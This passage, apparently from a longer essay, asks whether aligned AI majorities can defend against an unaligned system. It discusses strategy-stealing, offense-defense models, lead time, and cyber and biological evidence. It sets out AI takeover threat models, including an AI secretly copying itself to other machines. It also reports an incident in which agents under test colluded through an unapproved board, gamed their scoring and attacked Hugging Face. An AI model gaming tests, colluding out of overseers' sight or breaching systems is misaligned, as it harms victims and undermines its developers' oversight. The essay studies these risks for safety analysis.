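This is a good reply for research and negotiation, but some defences take calendar time however fast anyone thinks. Suppose an attack needs ten years of research and one month of building, while the defence needs ten years of research and two years of building. At today's pace, the defence takes about 1.2 times as long as the attack. If AI makes research a hundred times faster but construction no faster, the attack takes just over two months and the defence takes about 25 months, more than eleven times as long. Faster thinking helps defenders most when they can also build quickly, or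 when they start building before they know exactly what the attack will be.

### Greater resources and copied strategies

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano begins his case for the majority by supposing that an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, had argued that people should then end up with 99% of the influence over the future, because they can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group is as good as the AI at gaining influence, each should end up with as much of it.

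The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can later use it for whatever they decide they want. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes show that an opponent has no winning strategy, because the player could use the same strategy first.

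The assumption requires alignment, because people whose AI doesn't work for them can't copy the plans of an AI that thinks better than they do. The size of the alignment tax matters too. As an invented example, suppose the unaligned AI's resources grow by 50% a year and the tax reduces everyone else's growth to 45%. Starting with 1% of the world's resources, the AI would take about 136 years to catch up with everyone else combined. If the tax reduced everyone else's growth to 25%, the AI would take about 25 years. A low tax gives the majority much more time, although that time shrinks if the whole economy grows faster.

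Christiano lists ten other ways the assumption could fail. One is that people are physically fragile. An unaligned AI could threaten to kill them, and they might have no equally serious threat to make in return because the AI doesn't need air or food.

People also care about the present. If they devote only a fifth of their resources to long-term influence while the AI devotes all of its own, they put in 19.8 units to the AI's 1, and the AI's share rises from 1% to almost 5%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics. In the comments, the cryptographer Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage might make people lose much of the future's potential value.

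Christiano was more worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The majority would then shrink without any fighting. A low alignment tax helps here only if people can tell which systems are aligned.

Wei Dai's main objection is that people misjudge what will serve their goals, and an aligned AI that defers to its user will go along with the user's mistakes. An unaligned AI has no user to hold it back and can exploit other people's errors. People may also be unable to copy some of its strategies because they are too complex or subtle to understand. Christiano replied that users needn't choose the strategy themselves, because they can ask their AI to acquire resources for them and make sure they remain in control. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was assuming narrow instructions when arguing that the AI is safe and much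 broader ones when arguing that it's competitive. Christiano denied this, and they didn't resolve the disagreement.

If Wei Dai is right, part of the alignment tax won't show up on tests of reasoning. An aligned system might match an unaligned one on every benchmark and still lose a conflict because it has to wait for a confused general to approve its plan.

The strategy-stealing assumption also applies only to competition for influence that a group can keep and use. Copying an attacker's method of mass destruction wouldn't protect the 99 groups, because it would only let each of them destroy the world too. The assumption is therefore a better answer to an AI that slowly accumulates money and power than to one that can kill everyone, the case Bensinger had in mind.

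### Leaving an unaligned system little room to grow

Aligned systems might contain an unaligned one without fighting it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano argues that they can consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. Free energy here means unused opportunities, such as profitable work that nobody is doing, idle computing power or unfixed software flaws.

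An unaligned system released into a world with no other advanced AI might earn a billion dollars in its first year by doing office work at a tenth of the usual wage, and spend the money on chips. If aligned systems already did that work at cost, it would earn almost nothing and would have to bid against them for the chips. Christiano adds that aligned systems can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research and by demonstrating convincingly what unaligned AI might do; none of these contributions has to be decisive on its own.

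The argument requires capable aligned systems to exist before the dangerous unaligned one does. Christiano thinks they will, because he expects AI to improve step by step. Developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and he expects this training to eliminate the kind of system Yudkowsky often imagines, which conceals its abilities until it can win. Christiano therefore expects that before an AI can design molecular machines, others will be able to do something slightly less impressive. By then, he writes, those others will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research. His argument therefore doesn't show that people are safe, since an earlier and less spectacular system might cause the catastrophe.

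Law-abiding systems also can't profit from crime. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, point out that theft can be highly profitable and is mostly left undone because it's illegal. An unaligned AI could break into banks and data centres, trade on the dark web and manipulate people, however many aligned systems were competing for honest work. Barten and Martin also suspect that an AI may need only a small economic footprint to take over. Defenders can partly answer the point about crime, because they can remove opportunities for theft legally, for example by fixing a bank's software. The second point is harder to answer, since limiting an AI's wealth doesn't help if it can take over with little money.

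### When defence would fail

In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre tries to specify when aligned systems would be unable to protect everyone. On his account, defence fails if powerful AI systems have a means of fighting that both favours the attacker or the more intelligent side and can be developed and used cheaply or quietly.

A means of attack favours the attacker if it is harder to defend against than to use. If defending were as easy as attacking, building defences would make at least as much sense as striking first.

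Intelligence is a separate matter. Tyre imagines two AI systems, each controlling a fleet of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other 150, and considers how many extra drones the less intelligent one would need to make up the difference. He leaves this open, but a simple formula shows what is at stake. Suppose a side's strength is

R × q^e

where R is its resources, q is its intelligence and e is how much intelligence counts in that kind of conflict. If e is 2, the less intelligent side needs 2.25 times as many drones. If e is 10, it needs about 58 times as many. A majority with 99% of the drones would win either way, while one with 95% would win the first battle and lose the second.

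Cost and secrecy determine whether a ban is feasible. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, and the main protection against them is the threat of retaliation. But they require scarce uranium and a long, complicated development process, so other countries have been able to limit them to about nine states. Yudkowsky's favourite example of an AI attack faces neither obstacle. In this example, an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the proteins, which begin building microscopic weapons. Tyre assumes this would cost a few hundred dollars.

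If no such means of attack exists, Tyre accepts that many relatively aligned systems could defeat even the most powerful system in the world, provided that system isn't much more capable than the next best and the others don't collude with it. The second condition makes the defence depend more on alignment, because many copies of one model could all fail at once if that model is less aligned than people believe.

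### Attackers choose where to fight

Tyre thinks the conditions for failure probably hold, because an attacker can choose any method while a defender has to be ready for all of them. If defence is easier in nineteen kinds of conflict and attack is easier in a twentieth, the attacker will choose the twentieth, just as the sea floods Hirshleifer's island over its lowest dyke.

Tyre adds that the balance between attack and defence changes with technology. Armoured knights dominated European battlefields until longbows and firearms made them vulnerable. Even if the first AI systems able to do science and engineering leave defenders with the advantage, he expects a new generation a few months later to "re-roll the dice".

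One reader objected that winning on one front seldom wins a war. Russia could attack Ukraine in any way available to it and still failed to conquer it. In the First World War, German submarines at one point severely restricted Allied shipping in the Atlantic, but even complete success there wouldn't have decided the war.

Tyre says he is unsure what to make of this. He suggests that aggressors usually want to take territory or goods rather than annihilate the people who have them, and notes that Russia has the means to destroy Ukraine. He also suspects that history is a biased sample, because when one side has an overwhelming advantage, there may be no war long enough to be remembered.

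The point about annihilation seems right, so past conquests are a poor guide to an AI that doesn't care whether anybody survives. But until robots can run the power stations and replace broken chips, killing everyone would also shut down the AI within weeks or months. An AI that aims to keep running therefore has to build up machinery first, which gives defenders something to notice and time to respond. This constraint wouldn't hold back a developer that intends mass murder or a system that doesn't plan ahead.

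Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 independent ways to attack, each with a 30% chance of favouring the attacker. At least one then almost certainly does. But to cause a catastrophe, an attack must also be cheap or easy to hide (say a 30% chance) and decisive on its own (say 10%). The probability that at least one of the 20 meets all three requirements is 17%. Over ten generations of technology, each with a fresh set of 20, it rises to 84%. On these invented numbers, the objection is a good reason to doubt that defence will fail soon, but a weak reason to rely on defence indefinitely without also limiting who can attack.

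Barten and Martin take a similar view of the weakest front in their "single domain theorem", under which the entire defence fails if an attacker can win in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. This is true almost by definition, so people who disagree about the danger disagree about whether any such domain exists.

The theorem shows the limits of layered defence, which Barten and Martin still consider the most promising approach. They compare it to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers holes in the one before it. In their example, an AI that manages logistics passes its alignment tests and then secretly copies itself onto other machines. Security software detects odd traffic, a separate monitor detects excessive use of computing power, and the operators isolate the AI before it can do more.

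If four independent layers of defense each stop 80% of attacks, only 0.16% of attacks get through all four. But suppose only one of those layers works against an engineered virus after its release. The attacker then succeeds 20% of the time, and adding network monitoring as a fifth layer would not change that. A second layer against the virus would help more, cutting the attacker's chance of success to 4% on the same assumptions.

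Barten and Martin rate the balance between attack and defence in several domains, and judge that biology now strongly favours the attacker. They call these ratings speculative, so measured results in cybersecurity and biology are a better guide where they exist. They conclude that the overall balance remains uncertain, and that a world with many AI systems might face an existential threat even after researchers have solved alignment.

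They also give a reason for hope, which is that an unaligned system may not wait until it is sure to win. If it expects its developer to replace it within months, it might attack now despite a poor chance of success, because later it would have no chance at all. It might cripple power and payment systems, or blackmail people into helping it. That could do terrible damage, but a majority with aligned AI would face a weaker opponent than the one in Yudkowsky's example, and would get a warning that is hard to dismiss.

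### Defenders who have to obey the law

An aligned AI acts for people or organisations that courts can hold responsible, so in practice it has to respect the law. An unaligned AI can break any law that gets in its way, which Barten and Martin think could put aligned AI at a major disadvantage.

The size of the disadvantage depends on who runs the defensive system. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but has few legal options outside them. A police force has wider powers, but it has to wait for a crime and can't act abroad. An army can act abroad but risks starting a war. A secret service can operate more freely, though discovery might still lead to escalation.

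The law matters most when the developer is a holdout. If a careful company's system escapes by accident, the company will presumably ask for help, and anyone it asks can legally shut the system down. A developer that denies the danger or wants its AI to take over won't give permission. Barten and Martin note that defenders might then be able to act only after the AI had broken a law, and that a patient AI might gain much power through persuasion without breaking any.

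Defenders have advantages of their own. They can raise money openly, hire staff, speak to the public with some credibility and work with the authorities. Most protective measures are also legal, including fixing software, screening orders for DNA and stockpiling masks. The law restricts defenders mainly when they need to access someone else's data centre. Governments could relax the rules for defensive AI, but Barten and Martin warn that looser rules might threaten people too, and would be hard to pass before the public understood the danger.

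This suggests preparing the legal powers in advance. Defenders can wait two weeks for a court order if an attack takes a year to develop, but not if it takes two days. For them to respond lawfully in time to the faster attack, a legislature would need to have already authorised someone to act first and explain afterwards.

### How investment changes the balance

Whether attack or defence has the advantage depends on what the attacker wants, how the two sides fight and who they are. It can also depend on how much they spend, even if both always spend the same amount. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* describes the idea that there is a single balance as the most important misconception about the subject.

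Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show this with a model of hackers looking for unknown flaws in software. A system contains N flaws. The attacker spends enough effort to find A of them on average and the defender enough to find D, and neither effort affects which flaws the other side happens to find. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The number of usable flaws that the attacker can expect is then

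A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither A nor D exceeds N. The attacker finds A flaws, and (N − D) / N is the fraction that the defender has missed.

With ten flaws, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Spending the attacker needs to expect one usable flaw, compared with the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 63% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 63% |
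| 9 | 0.9 | 111% |
| 10 | 0 | No amount is enough |

More spending on both sides helps the attacker at first, because when each side finds only a few flaws, they are rarely the same ones. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has fixed most of them, so most of the attacker's extra discoveries are useless. When the defender has found all ten, the attacker has none left to exploit.

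The same happens in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossings, each with room for one unit of troops, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a crossing to break through. If both countries have three units, the defender puts 0.3 units at each crossing, the attacker sends one unit to each of three crossings, and 1.2 units get through. If both have five, the defender can put half a unit at every crossing and nobody gets through. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian border uncovered in 1940, partly because of the cost, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both sides had invested twice as much.

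In the hacking model, a majority's nine-to-one spending advantage over an attacker might be worth little or might be decisive, depending on whether the defenders' total budget is large enough to find nearly every flaw. With ten flaws in total, the attacker can never expect more than 0.28 usable ones. But a large network might contain 1,000. If the attacker finds 56 of those and the defenders find 500, the attacker still has about 28 to use, and one may be enough. Doubling both budgets leaves the attacker with none.

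Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that more spending eventually favours defence if full protection at any one point stops an attack there, defenders can afford full protection at every point, and an attacker must get through at least one point to succeed. They doubt that missile defence meets these conditions, though defence against swarms of drones might. If a shield lets through one missile in ten however much a country spends, an attacker with enough missiles will still destroy some cities.

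Software doesn't meet the conditions perfectly either. Programmers keep adding flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than new ones appear. Defenders benefit from finding the same flaws as the attacker, and two sides using similar AI tools would probably find many of the same ones. A holdout with unusual methods would be more dangerous in this respect than one running a copy of the model everyone else uses.

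Defenders may also be able to avoid searching for individual flaws. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* notes that an attacker only has to show that some flaw exists, whereas a defender has to show that none do. But a general proof can be easier than checking every case. For instance, a programming language that prevents a whole class of memory errors protects a program from errors of that kind that nobody has found. If AI makes such proofs easy to produce, defenders might reach the bottom row of the table without finding each flaw.

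### Lead time and sudden jumps

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides act at once, but careful developers who are ahead of the holdouts can start earlier. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's *The polarity problem* models a conflict in which the first advanced AI attacks a later one. The attack succeeds if it takes less time than the later system's lag behind the first plus the time needed to build a defence. When the lag averages ten times the attack time, the attacker wins almost every time. When an attack takes about twice as long as the lag and defence is quick, the attacker's chance of winning falls to about 0.3%.

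Here the attacker is the one that lags. If careful developers have a lead time of L, the holdout's attack succeeds when

L + attack time < defence time

If an attack takes one month and the defence takes twelve, the careful developers need a lead of at least eleven months. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and a lead of that length would leave defenders four months short. They would also have to know what to prepare for and begin at once. Delay is part of the alignment tax, so a careful developer that spends six months of a seven-month lead making a system safe has only one month left to use that system for defence.

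A sudden jump in capability could let a holdout overcome the majority. Suppose a holdout discovers a method that, within a few days, makes its system ten times as intelligent as anyone else's. Under the formula for strength, if e is 2, the majority would lose even with 99% of the resources. Gradual progress is unlikely to put a holdout that far ahead.

The majority also couldn't copy the holdout's strategy, because copying it requires similar abilities. Earlier systems will have taken only the opportunities they could see, and a much better scientist or hacker will see others. In the hacking example, suppose defenders have fixed all ten flaws that existing tools can find, and a new system can detect those ten and ten more. If it finds ten of the 20 at random, on average five will still work, although the defenders expected none to.

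A jump would also weaken the lesson that a defender can survive losing on one front. A country can lose control of the Atlantic without losing the war if it has time to build escort ships and recover. After a jump, the attacker might win on several fronts before anyone had recovered on the first.

Christiano accepts much of this. He agrees that if extremely powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm, people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over their future. Another participant in the 2022 exchange thought the crux was whether one system could rapidly gain enormous power compared with the rest of the world. If it could, aligned systems that are competitive in ordinary work wouldn't help unless they stayed competitive during that rapid gain.

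Yudkowsky expects sharp gains in AI capability, a view Christiano calls "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". Christiano expects AI to speed up its own development much as human researchers do, with no threshold at which a system suddenly becomes able to improve itself. He still thinks AI could go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. He also sees a real chance that the world will become unrecognisable within months of AI's first large effects.

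Very fast progress makes a lead more valuable even if there's no jump. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a developer with a seven-month lead has about four times as much as its rivals. If it grows a thousandfold a year, the same lead gives the developer about 56 times as much. This larger advantage helps if the careful developers are ahead, but it is very bad if a reckless one is.

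A careful developer could equally be the one to make a jump in capability. Its aligned system might then find flaws or design vaccines long before any holdout could exploit these weaknesses. The system might also be powerful enough to stop the holdouts from deploying at all. A developer that expected its advantage to last only a few months would have to decide quickly which to attempt.

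## Evidence on attack and defence from cybersecurity and biology

Arguments about whether an aligned majority can withstand an unaligned system have relied mostly on invented numbers. Cybersecurity has some real data, because AI systems already attack and defend computer networks. Biology has less, because nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question, but many people expect defence to fail there first.

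### An attack on an unwatched network

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The paper reports that the two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run, without human help.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had left a weak route into its earlier networks for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. AISI gave the models only the goal of gaining administrative control of the imaginary company's research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. *GPT-6.2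 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A model with a 75% success rate would succeed in twelve runs in a row only about 3% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably higher than 75%. We can infer less about other networks, because every run attacked the same one.

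Progress has been fast. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an older and much weaker test network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. The network had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. On the other hand, the models had no internet access, and AISI considers the results a lower bound.

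For our question, the test's most important limitation is that it had no security team. It shows that a model can get through a carefully designed but unwatched network for less than the price of a night in many hotels, but not how often defenders would have caught the model during those 15 hours. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders for this reason. RAND also saw one model use access that a different model had gained, so a victim who only partly cleans up after one attack may make the next one cheaper.

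Other targets have resisted attack better. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category.

### Twice as many flaws

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own software. The French technology site Clubic reported that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks which flaws attackers use, attributes most of the rise to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

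Even with a steady share, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 out of the 2025 total to about 1,400 out of 100,000. If AI were finding only obscure flaws that no attacker could use, the share should have fallen.

Counts of published attack code are an unreliable guide to the danger. Peterson (2026) finds in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that AI has increased the number of postings that claim to demonstrate an attack. But when VulnCheck's reviewers reject a posting, the most common reason is that it contains no attack code.

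A well-funded defender can fix flaws quickly. The news site Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and that Microsoft credits language models for the volume. Microsoft owns the code, employs the people who repair it and can send many fixes in one update, but much of the software the world depends on has no such owner.

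### Early access for defenders

Through Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026, Anthropic gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so they can look for flaws in important software before attackers have an equally good tool. OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, gives approved security specialists a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses requests less often.

The head start lasts until attackers can get a comparable model without restrictions, most likely an open-weight one. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes AISI tests in which open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. In 2025, AISI found gaps of six to ten months.

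In that time, defenders have to find a flaw, check that it's real, report it to the software's maintainers and write a fix. Everyone who uses the software then has to install the fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) indicate where this work piles up.

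| Step | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|
| Finding | 37,966 possible flaws in about seven months |
| Checking | By October, Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of 29,000 by hand |
| Reporting | 4,866 reported and not marked fixed; 193 still to be reported |
| Fixing | 217 marked fixed, only 15 of them since early September |
| Installing | Typically three months, even for flaws that attackers already exploit |

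The three-month figure for installing comes from the credit-rating company Moody's. If defenders have a head start of four to seven months, that leaves them one to four months for everything else.

Checking is slow because it still needs people. Anthropic said in October that its "human capacity to validate these findings" was the bottleneck, and it began letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. This shifts the checking to maintainers, who may have even less time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and examined 34 of them. He found that 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor and nine needed more study.

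*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026), by a former head of security for the Go programming language, argues that finding flaws is no longer the scarce skill, because anyone can ask a model to do it. Valsorda adds that sorting real flaws from false ones is probably a bottleneck for attackers too. If so, the backlog of vulnerability reports is less alarming than it looks. But an attacker can stop after finding one flaw that works, while a maintainer has to go through every report.

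A published fix doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it, and it can alert attackers to the flaw. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) makes this point about serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. When many organisations depend on the same code, they also have to coordinate what they publish and when. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more such cases as people use AI to search the same basic software for flaws.

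The public ledger shows only part of Glasswing's record, which VulnCheck calls damning. It doesn't count flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly repair (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). VulnCheck's list has 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws weren't very dangerous, but we would also expect few exploited flaws if defenders had fixed them in time.

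The ledger also provides a rough way to apply Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which more effort on both sides helps the attacker until each side finds about half of all flaws. About 23% of the public entries are duplicates. If these are mostly flaws that somebody else had already found, other searchers may have found about a quarter of all flaws, which would still be in the range where more effort helps the attacker. This estimate is probably too high, because easy flaws are more likely to be found twice and some duplicates may be Anthropic's own repeated reports.

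Delays are much shorter when one organisation controls every step. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform for faulty settings. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of unaligned OpenAI agents attacked a real company while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in environments that were supposed to be isolated. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three investigators came from Redwood Research.

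About 1,200 agents communicated through a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test, and that they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the test was scored. According to a passage quoted by a commenter on Greenblatt's investigation, one agent described the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

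Hugging Face noticed the intrusion in the week of 13 July, about a week after the incident began by OpenAI's dating. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the attackers reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. The company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that it ended the attack by closing the routes the agents had used, rebuilding the affected systems and replacing the stolen credentials. A week after the disclosure, ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted its models were responsible.

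Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with other companies' frontier models, but their guardrails blocked the work. It then turned to GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Guardrails that protect the public from attackers can also leave victims without help. Early-access programmes could prevent this if they approve defenders before an emergency.

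OpenAI had the second-highest score in the Future of Life Institute's safety index that month, so it is hardly a developer that spends nothing on safety. The attack came from an internal test, before any decision about deployment. A developer can therefore intend to pay the full alignment tax on the product it releases and still do harm with a system it hasn't finished aligning. In the simple model of holdouts, some of m comes from developers like this.

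The incident also makes Eli Tyre's worry about collusion between AI systems more concrete, because hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately cooperated in breaking the rules.

More encouragingly, a much smaller company than OpenAI stopped the attack and recovered. But these agents were mainly after information about a test. A system trying to survive would have had more reason to hide, copy itself elsewhere and return after the clean-up. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one we get.

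The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact their report. They say that, apart from the exceptions they state, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Some readers criticised the company for setting such restrictive terms.

### Why biological defence takes longer

A software company can send a fix around the world in hours, but people usually have to test, manufacture and deliver a biological defence.

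Moderna settled on the design of its covid vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 326 days after the sequence appeared. An AI that designed Moderna's vaccine instantly would have saved two days. Distribution took longer, and in July 2021 only about 1% of people in low-income countries had received a dose.

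The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine development, wants to cut the time to a usable vaccine to 100 days. Even that could be too slow on its own. If 100 people have a disease and the number doubles every three days, everyone on Earth would be infected after about 79 days. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but defenders still need to slow the spread while they wait for a vaccine.

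They also need governments to pay for preparation. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which are the fastest kind to redesign.

Attackers also face physical obstacles. Handling microbes takes equipment and practical skill, and experienced groups have failed at it. But an attacker who made a contagious disease would not have to manufacture a dose for every victim, while defenders might need billions of doses of vaccine.

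### How much AI helps a novice

Tests of knowledge suggest that AI could help a novice a great deal. The Virology Capabilities Test, published by Götting and colleagues in April 2025, consists of questions about solving practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22% on average on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%.

In a February 2026 study from Scale AI and SecureBio, novices answered biology questions and did computer-based tasks with either language models or ordinary internet access. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Most of the novices with models also said the safeguards gave them little difficulty.

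Laboratory work gave a different result. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little experience. They spent up to eight weeks on harmless exercises that together resemble the work of producing a virus, half with language models and half with only the internet. About four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%). These numbers are far too small to show a difference between the groups.

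The group with AI models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with AI slightly reducing a novice's chances or more than doubling them.

These results are consistent with each other if most novices are limited by practical skill rather than information. The laboratory trial is the most realistic of the three studies, but it tested models from mid-2025, and today's are far more capable. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from better advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully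 help novices.

### Screening and early warning

Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for dangerous sequences. This screening works much like security software, and AI can weaken it in a similar way. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs no longer recognised them. The team worked entirely on computers and didn't make any of the proteins.

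The team then helped the makers of the screening programs improve their software. Afterwards, the programs caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to still work. A program that misses 3% can be a strong defence if someone investigates the orders it catches, but if companies only cancel those orders, a determined customer can try again.

Screening also depends on every company doing it. In a test MIT researchers published in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus. The US government's screening framework covered only purchases made with federal research money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

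If prevention fails, an early warning gives defenders more time. Researchers in Houston found measles virus in wastewater samples from 7 January 2025, ten days before local authorities confirmed two cases. If infections double every three days, a response that starts ten days earlier faces about a tenth as many.

They knew they were looking for measles, though. Finding a new disease means sequencing all the genetic material in a sample and recognising what doesn't belong. This costs more and usually needs more infections to produce a clear signal. AI could help with the analysis, but people still have to collect the samples and act on the results.

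### Buterin's argument that attack and defence grow together

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks pessimists often assume that the attacker's technology improves while everyone else's stays the same. *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025) examines a scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. By then, the scenario's AI can also transform the economy and cure major diseases.

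Buterin argues that these assumptions conflict. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors. He also expects cybersecurity to favour defenders in the long run, because AI that is very good at finding flaws can help people write software with almost none. He concludes that people should put more effort into making the world harder to attack, instead of counting on a single well-meaning group to dominate it.

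This objection is strong against scenarios in which the attacker commands a vast industrial economy and the defenders have barely changed, but weaker against an attack that needs little industry. An AI might be able to help design a disease years before any AI can refit the world's buildings, and abilities that defenders gain later would not help them in the meantime.

Being able to build a defence also doesn't guarantee that anyone will build it. In eight weeks, Glasswing added almost 12,000 possible flaws to its total, while the ledger gained 15 fixes. Installing filters would take money, workers and the consent of millions of building owners, who may see no reason to hurry before an attack. Buterin could reply that a sufficiently capable AI would help with all of this, including persuading the owners, but it would have to start early enough, and the second-strongest AI would have to be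 on our side.

### Extrapolating to a far more capable system

The limits on attackers in these studies may not hold for a much stronger AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt on Zero Energy, but a model that AISI tested in November succeeded every time. The score of zero in the hardest category of Irregular's test could rise just as quickly. Criminals exploit only a small share of flaws because their time and interests are limited, but an AI that can run thousands of attacks at $168 each has much more time. A system that could hire skilled technicians or control laboratory robots wouldn't be limited by a novice's lack of manual skill.

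The evidence on defenders' delays applies better to AI. A company that takes three months to install a fix for a flaw criminals are already using won't install it sooner because the attacker is more intelligent. Aligned AI could speed up the checking of flaws and perhaps some medical testing, but the delays measured today are still a reasonable starting point for estimating how much lead time defenders would need.

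The evidence also comes only from attacks that somebody noticed. Hugging Face could describe its intruders because it detected them, and VulnCheck can count a flaw as exploited only after someone has detected its use, so an AI that was good at hiding would be missing from both records.

Cyberattacks are also unusually easy to recover from. Hugging Face rebuilt its systems and kept operating, and companies recover from serious attacks every week. A low rate of disaster in cybersecurity is therefore poor evidence of a low d in biology, where deaths can't be undone.

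A useful next test would pit AI attackers against AI defenders of the same generation, on a monitored network where alarms have consequences. If the defenders usually won, that would support Christiano's view that aligned systems can compete with unaligned ones of equal ability, at least in that domain. The test wouldn't cover a sudden jump in capability, because the defenders would already have a model as good as the attackers'.

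## Pivotal acts: stopping other projects before they deploy

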